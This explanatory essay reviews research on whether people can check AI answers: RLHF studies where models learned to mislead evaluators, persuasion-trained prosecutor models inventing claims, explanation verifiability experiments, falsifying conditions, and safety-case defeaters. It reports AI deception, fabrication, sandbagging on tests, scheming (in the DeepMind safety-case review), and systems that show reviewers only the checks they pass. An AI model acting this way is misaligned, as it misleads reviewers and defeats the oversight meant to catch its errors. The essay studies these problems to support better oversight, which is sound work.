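The finding is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the stories were cut so short during training that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the stories. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on whether they sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues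 gave the full stories to both and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. In a reply published with the critique on LessWrong, the original researchers argue that the missing story text is realistic, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text. This is true of some reviewers, but it does not explain why the model saw so little of the story. The original experiment is better evidence about training without access to the facts than about training on human approval in general.

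The newest direct evidence comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models to act as prosecutors using evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the models were rewarded only for raising a juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When the juror started out sceptical, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the models were rewarded for persuading the juror whether they used honest tactics or invention.

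The juror was another AI model, so the experiment does not show how people would react. The reward was also cruder than ordinary human approval, since people who rate answers usually try to reward correct ones. Wei and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the models which tactics were acceptable, showing them honest examples, and penalising dishonest tactics during training.

Other studies found similar effects. In political conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that when training made models more persuasive, it also tended to make their claims less accurate. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than an older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that one common form of training on preferences made errors harder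 to spot from a model's justifications, as judged by AI raters.

### When persuasion helps

A persuasive explanation of a right answer can prevent a mistake. If a property manager wrongly believes that a tenant cannot leave, a clear argument from clause 14 may change the manager's mind. People often need this kind of help. Berger and colleagues found that people's errors came mostly from ignoring good advice.

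Some results from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* support this reply. On the earlier questions in the 420-person experiment, participants without feedback accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones when the AI simply stated an answer they disagreed with. When it argued for the answer in conversation, they accepted 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones, increases of 56 and 16 points. This comparison was exploratory, and the assistants' records may have affected the result, because the right answers came from assistants that were always right on these questions and the wrong answers from assistants that were always wrong.

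Making explanations more persuasive can help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones only if wrong answers are harder to defend and reviewers notice when the defence is weak. One question described a sourdough starter that doubled in size every day and reached its full size on day 10, and asked participants when it was half that size. The correct answer is day 9. GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue for day 5.

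A more capable model may be better at holding a false position. GPT-4.5 gave up in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, while GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. The GPT-4.5 figure excludes the sourdough question, which the researchers had removed before they tested GPT-5.

Reviewers also need to know something about the subject, because persuasiveness was a poor guide to the truth for people who were unsure of their own view. Across the four experiments, the researchers estimated that when participants were 50% confident in their view, AI persuaders did only about 1 percentage point better with right answers than with wrong ones. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points, mostly because people who were confidently right refused to change their minds.

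During training, the reward must depend on whether the answer is right. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

Developers can also make an explanation less persuasive when the model's confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues adjusted explanations to reflect the model's confidence, and people became better at telling which answers were likely to be right. This works only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, and training for persuasion may weaken that tendency. Wei and colleagues asked different versions of their models whether the same invented claims were true, and versions from later in training were worse at recognising that the claims were invented.

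## When does an explanation let a reviewer check the answer?

A reviewer can check an answer from its explanation when following the explanation takes much less work than solving the problem, and when a wrong answer leaves a fault the reviewer can see. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. The benefit they have in mind is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

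Verification can produce this benefit even when the AI is poor. Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the problem alone when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, together they are right with probability

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

provided that the person does as well on the AI's mistakes as on other problems. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly. Someone who would label 80% correctly alone reaches 82% with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and someone who would manage 50% reaches 55%. The AI's mistakes cost these people only the time they spend checking. A person with no way to check must either follow the AI or ignore it, and then the pair cannot beat the better of the two.

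### Paths through a maze

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI is asked whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and highlights one. A reviewer may have to explore most of the maze to find a route, but can check the highlighted one just by following it and looking for walls in the way.

They compare the highlighted route to a certificate, a term from computer science for information that makes a solution quick to check. For example, suppose the points of a network must be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 30 points has 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible colourings, but checking a proposed colouring takes only one look at each link. Mazes are far easier for a computer to solve than colouring problems, so the two are alike only in that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

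A valid route proves that the maze has a way out. If the highlighted route runs through a wall, the maze may still have another way out, and the reviewer has to solve it without help. If the AI answers "no", it has no route to highlight, but a designer could prove that answer by highlighting an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit.

Unlike an ordinary justification, a certificate cannot pass the check if the answer is wrong. In the lease case, the quotation from clause 14 is an ordinary justification, because it passes even if an amendment has removed the clause.

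Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the route would still help, because the reviewer has little left to find. But a small change to the question can make a route insufficient for checking the answer. In their next example, a maze has three exits, and the AI names the nearest one and shows the route to it. That route proves that the exit is reachable, but not that the others are further away. They predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would. They tested neither prediction, and the one about showing all three routes may be too hopeful. A reviewer could compare the routes, but could not tell whether the AI had missed a shorter one.

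In most tasks studied in explainable AI research, an explanation doesn't let a reviewer check the answer as easily as it does in the maze. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, although the critic ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are in the review, but they don't show whether it is positive overall. By contrast, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia stating that Einstein was born in Ulm does settle where he was born. Forecasts are even harder to check, because no fact available at the time of the prediction shows whether a defendant will reoffend.

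Spotting a bad explanation doesn't always tell a reviewer whether the answer is wrong either. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung as evidence, a doctor has reason to distrust the diagnosis. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to start the diagnosis again.

Fok and Weld cite work by Laughlin and Ellis, who found that a group solving maths problems needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it. This works only if the other members know enough to recognise a correct solution. Whether a reviewer can check an explanation therefore depends partly on what the reviewer knows.

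### The evidence from earlier studies

Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of earlier experiments. Each of its 29 rows pairs a task with a type of explanation. One column shows whether the explanation enabled verification, and another shows whether people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

| Explanation enabled verification | Team beat both | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
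| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 |
| No | No | 21 |

The perfect match is a reason to ask how Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification. They do not describe a procedure, such as asking people to rate the explanations without knowing the results. If knowing that an explanation had worked made them more likely to say it enabled verification, the table would support the thesis even if the thesis were false.

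This worry is small for most of the table. Of the 21 rows with no gain, 17 concern feature importance, a type of explanation that shows which inputs most influenced the model. A reviewer who knows that a defendant's age weighed heavily in a forecast can't tell from that whether the forecast will come true, and this is clear without seeing the results.

It is less clear when explanations in words let a reviewer check an answer. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments for a right and a wrong answer about a long text they had not read in full. The arguments did not help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with a language model about exam questions and about 5,000-word stories, with five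 minutes for each question on a story. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model.

Fok and Weld mark the first explanation as not enabling verification and the second as enabling it. Chatting does let people ask follow-up questions and test the model for consistency. But people could not read the whole text in either experiment, and someone who had not seen the results might have given both explanations the same mark.

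The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues raises the same difficulty. Fok and Weld classify written explanations of logical reasoning questions as not enabling verification, yet ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students beat the AI's own score. A defender of the thesis could reply that these explanations do enable verification because students could check them against the passage, and this may well be true. But if researchers can reclassify explanations whenever they turn out to help, no result could count against the thesis.

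Some of the five positive rows are also weaker evidence than they look. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), people decided whether to accept a system's answers to factual questions. When they heard the answers, a supporting sentence from Wikipedia helped them tell right from wrong better than a confidence score did. All seven groups saw or heard the system's answers, so the experiment cannot show that people with the AI beat people alone. The researchers chose questions on which the system was right half the time, so the system was easy to beat. They also removed questions where the system was right but its explanation failed to support the answer. Even so, some of the explanations frequently misled people into accepting wrong answers.

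Bowman and colleagues had only five participants per task and left out the best one in each group, who had outperformed the model without help.

We can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring how much an explanation could help before looking at whether it did. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) partly does this by calculating the value of the information that an explanation gives or helps people use. In two earlier studies, it found that most of the potential benefit came from helping people use information already in the case. Using that information well could have raised their accuracy by roughly 10% in one study and 15% in the other, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction.

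### Making mistakes easier to see

A stronger test keeps the task the same and changes only how easily people can check the explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) did this in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which is another of the five positive rows. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it gave always ran through a wall.

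In the first study, highlighting the path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by saying that people weigh effort against benefit when they choose whether to solve the maze themselves, check the path, or accept the suggestion unchecked. A highlighted path saves little work on a small maze but replaces a long search on a large one.

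The researchers then compared several ways of showing the path on the largest mazes.

| What people saw when the AI was wrong | People | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested exit only | 85 | Highest, together with written directions |
| Written directions ("left, up, right") | 85 | No clear difference from the suggestion only |
| A highlighted path that crossed a wall | 85 | Lower than with written directions |
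| A highlighted path that stopped at the wall | 16 | No clear difference from the full path |
| A highlighted path that turned blue after the wall | 15 | 0% |

The written directions and the highlighted path contained the same information. A patient person could use either to verify the suggestion, but only the highlighted path reduced over-reliance. So an explanation that lets a reviewer check the answer in principle may not reduce over-reliance if checking is tedious.

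In a fourth study, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them $0.50 instead of $0.01. In a fifth, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They valued highlighted paths about 19 credits more than written directions.

The 0% figure is the most striking result but the least well supported. It comes from 15 people who each saw three wrong suggestions, in an exploratory study without preregistered hypotheses. The researchers also recruited these people separately from the larger groups.

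The experiment also removed the asymmetry in Fok and Weld's maze, because a broken path always meant a wrong exit. A real model can give a right answer with a faulty explanation, so a reviewer who rejects every answer with a visible fault will reject some right ones. The blue line also requires software that can detect when the path crosses a wall, and such software could simply withdraw the suggestion. Still, the blue line works like a falsifying condition that someone has already checked, and it shows that people rarely keep an answer once they can see it is wrong.

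Results with text are less clear. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two experiments in which the AI highlighted its answer in Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effect did not appear to be large. They suspect that people could easily skim even five paragraphs themselves. That explanation fits their account, but they proposed it only after seeing the results. The results are a difficulty for Fok and Weld, who treat factual questions with highlighted text from a trusted source as a clear case of verification.

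In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles. 30% of the answers were wrong. Some people used the full article, some the three most relevant passages, and some an explanation by a language model. The passages and the explanation both made checking faster without reducing accuracy, but people accepted more answers with the explanation and fewer with the passages. When people have both an explanation and sources, they can check one against the other, and in Sun's fact-checking experiment they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

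### Scoring a justification by the errors it exposes

These experiments measure what people do with an explanation. Zhu and colleagues propose a score for the justification itself, called error verifiability, which measures how well a person or a language model can judge whether an answer is correct after reading the justification.

The calculation starts with a judgement of each answer without its justification. The answers are then sorted into four cells by whether the answer is right and whether that first judgement was right. Each cell's score is the share of its answers that a rater judges correctly when shown the justification. The scores below are invented.

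| Answer | Judgement without the justification | What the justification needs to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | Expose the error | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Reject | Avoid making the error convincing | 0.80 |
| Right | Reject | Show that the answer is right | 0.70 |
| Right | Accept | Avoid raising false doubts | 0.95 |

Error verifiability is the average of the four cells, here (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.71. A rater who accepts everything scores 0 in the first two cells and 1 in the last two, for an average of 0.5 no matter how often the model is right.

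The measure is closely related to discrimination. If the two cells for right answers count equally, and so do the two for wrong answers, the invented rater accepts 82.5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Discrimination is then 42.5 points, and (1 + 0.425) / 2 gives 0.71 again. The four cells also show that this rater mostly struggles with errors that looked right from the start.

A score above 0.5 does not prove that the justification helped. The first judgements always average 0.5, because they are all wrong in two cells and all right in the other two. A rater who thought about each answer a second time might correct some of the earlier mistakes and score higher, even without help from the justification. The measure is therefore better for comparing one justification with another than for comparing a justification with none.

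Zhu and colleagues made that second comparison in a study with 19 university students. Each student judged eight answers to competition maths problems with a justification and eight without. They were right 80.9% of the time with justifications and 83.6% without. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so it is not good evidence that justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped either. The students had passed a screening test and judged answers well without justifications, which left limited room for improvement.

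In all the other tests, language models, usually three, replaced the human raters. Their agreement with the students was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 when justifications were present and 0.48 when they were not (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers measured this agreement only on maths.

### Better models and better justifications

Making a model more accurate did not reliably make its errors easier to spot. The researchers followed Tulu 3.1, a small open model, through its training. One stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. It raised the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 65.9% to 82.2%. But among wrong answers that had looked right without a justification, the share that raters caught fell from 71.7% to 60.2%.

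Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers sound more fluent and so removed clues to the errors. This fall was the largest, but most of the other scores for wrong answers also fell at this stage, for both Tulu and a second small model, OLMo 2, across four sets of questions. Scores for right answers mostly rose, so the average did not always fall. On harder competition problems, the same stage raised Tulu's average verifiability from 0.755 to 0.779. The model also made fewer mistakes after the training, and the remaining ones may have been harder to catch whatever the justification.

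Larger models did no better overall. On the school problems, three small models had verifiability scores between 0.76 and 0.80. Four models the researchers class as frontier scored between 0.57 and 0.65, although they answered at least 92% of the problems correctly. When DeepSeek-V3, one of the four, gave a convincing wrong answer, raters caught the error only 7% of the time.

One exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest verifiability of the seven models on the competition problems, 0.833, while answering 90% of them correctly. The comparison is uneven, because strong models make few mistakes and tend to make them on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3 answered 98.5% of the competition problems correctly, so its scores for wrong answers there are based on the remaining 1.5%. The raters were also fairly small models, and may have missed errors that a more capable reader would have seen.

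Changing the style of the justifications did not help either. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, formal wording and shorter text, and all three lowered verifiability on the school problems for every model tested. Wording the least confident answers to sound uncertain made little difference, because the models' confidence often did not reflect whether they were wrong.

Two methods worked, and both added information from outside the original justification. For maths, a model compared the response with other responses to the same problem, then rewrote the justification to point out steps that might be wrong. This raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. It gave no consistent gain on factual questions, where a claim can be false without contradicting anything else in the text. For those, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten justification included a visible note beside any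 claim that was false or that the model could not verify. This raised verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09.

The second method needs a checker model with more knowledge than the model that answered. A reader who sees a note marking a claim as false can reject the answer without checking anything, by trusting the checker over the original model. Only language models rated the rewritten justifications, so it is unknown whether people would look up the flagged claims or trust the notes.

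## What makes a stated falsifying condition a real test?

A stated falsifying condition is a real test if a wrong answer would probably fail it and a right answer would probably pass. The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists test a theory by looking for what it rules out. "The tenant may leave on 60 days' notice" rules out an amendment that deletes clause 14, whereas "The tenant may be able to leave in some circumstances" rules out almost nothing. Nobody can refute the vaguer answer, and it helps the manager little.

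The standard objection comes from the physicist Pierre Duhem. A theory yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, so when the prediction fails, the theory's defenders can blame one of those assumptions instead. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed an unseen planet, Neptune, which they found in 1846. Some astronomers tried to explain Mercury's deviation the same way, but the planet they looked for did not exist.

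In the lease example, too, if the rent account shows arrears, a defender of the 60-day answer might reply that the tenant has paid but the bookkeeper has not yet recorded it. Popper accepted such rescues only if people could test them independently. This one qualifies because a bank statement would show whether the tenant had paid. But if the defender just insists that these arrears don't count, the condition was not a real test.

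### Three kinds of defeater

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason that, if true, would undo a claim, its evidence or the step between them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind of defeater for each of the three.

| Kind of defeater | Target | Lease example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Unless a later amendment removes clause 14 |
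| Undermining | The evidence | But the AI read a draft, not the signed lease |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Unless "tenant" in clause 14 means a subtenant |

The "unless" and "but" follow a convention that Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) set out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*.

Of the three examples, only the amendment is a falsifying condition. If the AI read a draft, the signed lease may still contain the same clause, in which case the answer is right by luck. If clause 14 concerns subtenants, another clause may give the tenant the same right. Either discovery should prompt the manager to recheck the lease, but the amendment is enough to reject the answer. Listing all three under "this answer is wrong if" would lead reviewers to reject some right answers.

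### What a passed check is worth

How much a passed check should reassure a reviewer depends on how often right and wrong answers pass it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer is wrong after a pass:

P(wrong | pass) = P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong) / [P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong) + P(right) × P(pass | right)]

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a check fails 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Then 60 wrong answers and 760 right ones pass, so an answer that passes has a 7.3% chance of being wrong, down from 20% before the check.

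A falsifying condition that holds shows the answer to be wrong, so a right answer can fail only if the reviewer's check of the condition goes wrong. The manager might mistake an amendment to clause 4 for one to clause 14, or see arrears that the tenant has already paid. The 5% stands for errors of this kind, which are an everyday form of Duhem's problem.

| What the reviewer checks | Wrong answers that fail | Right answers that fail | Risk after a pass | Risk after a failure |
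|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong condition | 70% | 5% | 7.3% | 77.8% |
| A weak condition | 10% | 5% | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| A justification equally likely for right and wrong answers | Same as for right answers | Same as for wrong answers | 20% | 20% |

The odds that an answer is wrong start at 0.25 (one to four). A pass multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, P(pass | wrong) / P(pass | right). This ratio is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, for the strong condition and 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for the weak one. For the justification it is exactly 1, so reading it should not change the reviewer's estimate, however convincing it sounds.

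A reviewer who accepts every answer that passes and rejects the rest would have a discrimination of 65 points with the strong condition (95% − 30%) and 5 points with the weak one. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people judging used-car prices managed about 12. The 65 is an invented best case, since it assumes that the reviewer always runs the check.

A second check helps only if it can catch errors that the first one missed. Two strong checks that err independently would bring the risk down to 2.4%, while looking twice through the same folder of amendments would leave it at about 7.3%. Barrett and colleagues give the general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when people would expect it from the claim but not from the first piece.

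The calculation also shows what is wrong with many conditions that look reasonable.

| "The answer is wrong if ..." | Problem |
|---|---|
| "... the lease provides otherwise." | Names nothing in particular, so the manager has to reread the whole lease |
| "... clause 14 does not mention 60 days." | Nearly every wrong answer would pass too |
| "... a court would read clause 14 differently." | Finding out costs more than answering the question again |
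| "... the tenant is a company that has been dissolved." | Easy to check, but accounts for very few errors |
| "... an amendment dated after the lease deletes clause 14." | None, if missed amendments are a common cause of error |

A falsifying condition needs to be specific because a vague one lets people decide afterwards what counts as a failure. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how engineers document defeaters and found that several in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." The paper's own example, for a drone that must detect other aircraft, is much more precise. It names glare near the horizon and partial cloud as the conditions in which the drone's sensors disagree, causing the drone to switch between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it.

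The time a check takes matters because the reviewer could always redo the task instead. Suppose the strong check takes 2 minutes and rereading the lease takes 30. If the manager rereads only when an answer fails the check, which happens 18% of the time, the average is 2 + 0.18 × 30 = 7.4 minutes per answer. That is about a quarter of the time needed to reread every lease, and it catches 140 of the 200 errors. With the weak check, the average would be only 3.8 minutes, but 180 errors would remain.

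The share of errors a reviewer catches by checking a condition is the share of errors the condition covers multiplied by the chance that the reviewer spots an error of that type. If missed amendments cause 10% of wrong answers, even a perfect search for amendments catches only that 10%, so it is a weak test of the whole answer.

### How engineers record and resolve doubts

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and medical devices often have to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case can easily turn into a long justification. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The people responsible for its safety case were documenting something they thought they already knew.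 The investigation found that they had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the reasons why a claim might be false, called defeaters, and try to resolve each one with evidence. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. The paper also compares the role of defeaters in an argument to that of falsification in science.

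Assurance 2.0, a related method, keeps the positive argument but also looks for reasons it might be wrong, which are called defeaters. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), makes a systematic search for them one of the method's main elements. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, an engineer can begin with a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here" and attach it to any part of the argument. Until someone investigates the doubt, that part counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the claim that the system is safe.

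If the engineers investigate the defeater and show that it is false, they keep it in the file as a comment so that a later reader with the same worry can see the answer. If it is true, they must change the argument, and perhaps the system. They may also accept a small problem as a residual risk if they explain why it is tolerable.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electrician who has installed a light. The argument that it works is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. A defeater then challenges the assumption that these three cover everything, because a light that works today may fail next week. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED addresses one cause of early failure, but the switch and wiring could also fail. The top claim is therefore unsupported until the electrician revises the argument to cover the future. All the original evidence was correct,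 and checking it again would not have revealed the gap.

This record contains more than a reviewer usually gets from an AI. When an AI that reads leases lists two falsifying conditions, it does not show which others it considered or why it dismissed them.

### Applying the method to frontier AI

Safety cases now appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers, as Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The reviewer of such a case is an executive or regulator, and the claim is that a model is safe to deploy.

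Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a draft argument that an AI system could not give attackers dangerous help with cyberattacks. One claim in their example is that the developer would take the system offline within a day if the safety claim stopped being true. The supporting evidence is a successful drill of the emergency procedure. The defeater, which would undermine the claim, is evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure, and a drill cannot rule that out.

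They also found that small doubts add up quickly. To have 95% confidence in a fragment of the argument with seven independent parts, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole fragment would be about 70%.

The most direct use of falsifying conditions comes from an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), because scheming on this scale would require both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and the model lacked at least one of these. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that six people spent about four person-months looking for flaws.

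The reviewers looked for cases that should be impossible if the argument were right. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. But in July 2024 a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody involved needed to hide anything, so the reviewers count both as direct counter-examples. A defender could answer that both were accidents and that DeepMind's claim concerned deliberate sabotage, but DeepMind would then need to make that limit explicit in the safety case.

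The reviewers asked whether DeepMind's test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the likelihood ratio again. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities needed to do harm in use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that could sandbag might pass whether or not it was dangerous, so Duhem's problem applies to passed tests as well as failed ones.

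They also recommended that the safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because it relies on the absence of some abilities that developers are trying to improve. They did not put numbers on the likelihoods, which they considered too subjective, and found the exercise more useful for making them think than for its results.

How much damage a defeater does depends on what else supports the claim. An ambiguity in clause 14, for example, matters less if the manager has a signed letter from the landlord confirming the 60 days. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case but relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards, so many defeaters that would defeat an argument from inability alone matter less to it. Some remain open in its table, and each marks a place where the case needs more evidence.

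### Can language models write the defeaters?

Writing defeaters by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. They compared the defeaters it wrote with 123 that people had written. The model fully matched more than half of the human-written defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

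GPT-3.5 struggled to identify defeaters that questioned an assumption behind the claim. For example, one CERN claim relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one could give a false reading, but the model never raised that possibility. This is a serious weakness for reviewers, because a model that has overlooked an assumption in its answer may well overlook it in its list of falsifying conditions too.

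GPT-3.5 also produced five reasonable defeaters for the drone that its analysts had not thought of. In one, the drone drains its battery by repeatedly dodging interference, such as bird attacks, which do happen. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched. The main comparison measured how many of the human-written defeaters the model found, not what share of its own suggestions were useful. If only five conditions in a list of 30 were good, a reviewer might reasonably stop reading before finding them all.

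Other evidence is more limited. Shahandashti and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Two researchers rated its answers 1.40 on average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The model could therefore answer questions about the notation and write sample defeaters, but the study did not test whether it could find a flaw in a real safety case.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to automate the task all used models from OpenAI's GPT series. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls such tools promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes rating defeaters with a trained classifier, arguing that expert ratings are too subjective.

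These studies used models far weaker than today's, so their error rates are out of date. They also tested models on claims that people had written, and it may be harder for a model to find a counterexample to its own answer.

Barrett and colleagues had a model estimate how likely each defeater was to be true. They ran a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, assigned them expert roles such as economist or policy analyst, and had them revise their estimates after seeing each other's. The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters in the cyberattack argument probabilities between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs gave similar figures, but every panellist was the same model, so agreement among panellists is weak evidence that the figures are right.

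### Tests that the system chooses for itself

A system that writes its own falsifying conditions can choose ones its answer will pass. Suppose it runs several checks privately and shows the reviewer only one that the answer passed. Right and wrong answers then both have a 100% pass rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the average risk stays at 20%, even if each check would have been a strong test had someone else chosen it.

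A model trained on human approval would learn to offer such conditions, without any intent to deceive, if reviewers preferred answers that survived their checks. Human authors can be tempted to do the same. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selecting defeaters so that a safety case looks more robust than it is. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, how they found it and, if it was dismissed, why. They accept that the cards don't rule out hacking, and they have not yet tested the cards with users.

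A better safeguard is to let someone else choose the tests. Barrett and colleagues recommend that challengers inside the company, and then outsiders, search for defeaters with the explicit aim of finding flaws. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence partly cancel out. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest trying to refute the claim with a full counter-case.

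Nobody will hire outside reviewers for one lease, but a property company could write one list of conditions for all its leases and prevent the system from changing it. It could also require the system to state its own conditions before opening the amendments and the rent account. If the company has old leases with known answers, it can measure how many of the system's wrong answers those conditions would have caught. That would replace the invented 70% and 5% with real figures.

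Even an honest list can look complete when it is not. Diemert and colleagues point out that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the evidence supports the claim with the question of whether the list includes every doubt. A manager who finds no amendment and no arrears may feel certain and stop looking. Some versions of eliminative argumentation measure confidence as the fraction of identified doubts that have been resolved, so a case with two out of two resolved gets the highest score no matter how many doubts were left off the list.

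Diemert and colleagues say that engineers should treat "unless there is an unidentified doubt" as a defeater in its own right, and should use their methods and experience to argue that they have probably missed little. But as a standard warning on an AI's answers, that phrase would be as vague as "Unless it doesn't work." It would be more useful to state what share of past errors the listed conditions have covered. If the share is 70%, the reviewer knows there is still a real risk of error when none of those conditions holds.

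The best-supported objection is that reviewers will not run the checks. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people never clicked on a source. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, states, "Evidence availability does not ensure scrutiny." It cites work in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when a helpful-looking diagram came with them. A list of falsifying conditions could have the same effect, because including ways to refute an answer makes the system look honest.

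In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose the manager runs the strong check on half of them and accepts the rest unread. The manager then accepts 910 answers, of which 130 (14.3%) are wrong. That is about twice the error rate the test could achieve.

Designers can slow people down, for example by making them give their own answer first. Zhu and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, report that such measures reduce over-reliance but don't make reliance more appropriate, because people also reject more correct AI answers. Making the check easier looks more promising, since people in the maze experiments caught far more errors when they could see them at a glance. Software could run the simple checks and display the results, leaving the reviewer to check only what software cannot, such as whether the landlord agreed to something by telephone.

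### Have researchers tested "wrong if" statements on reviewers?

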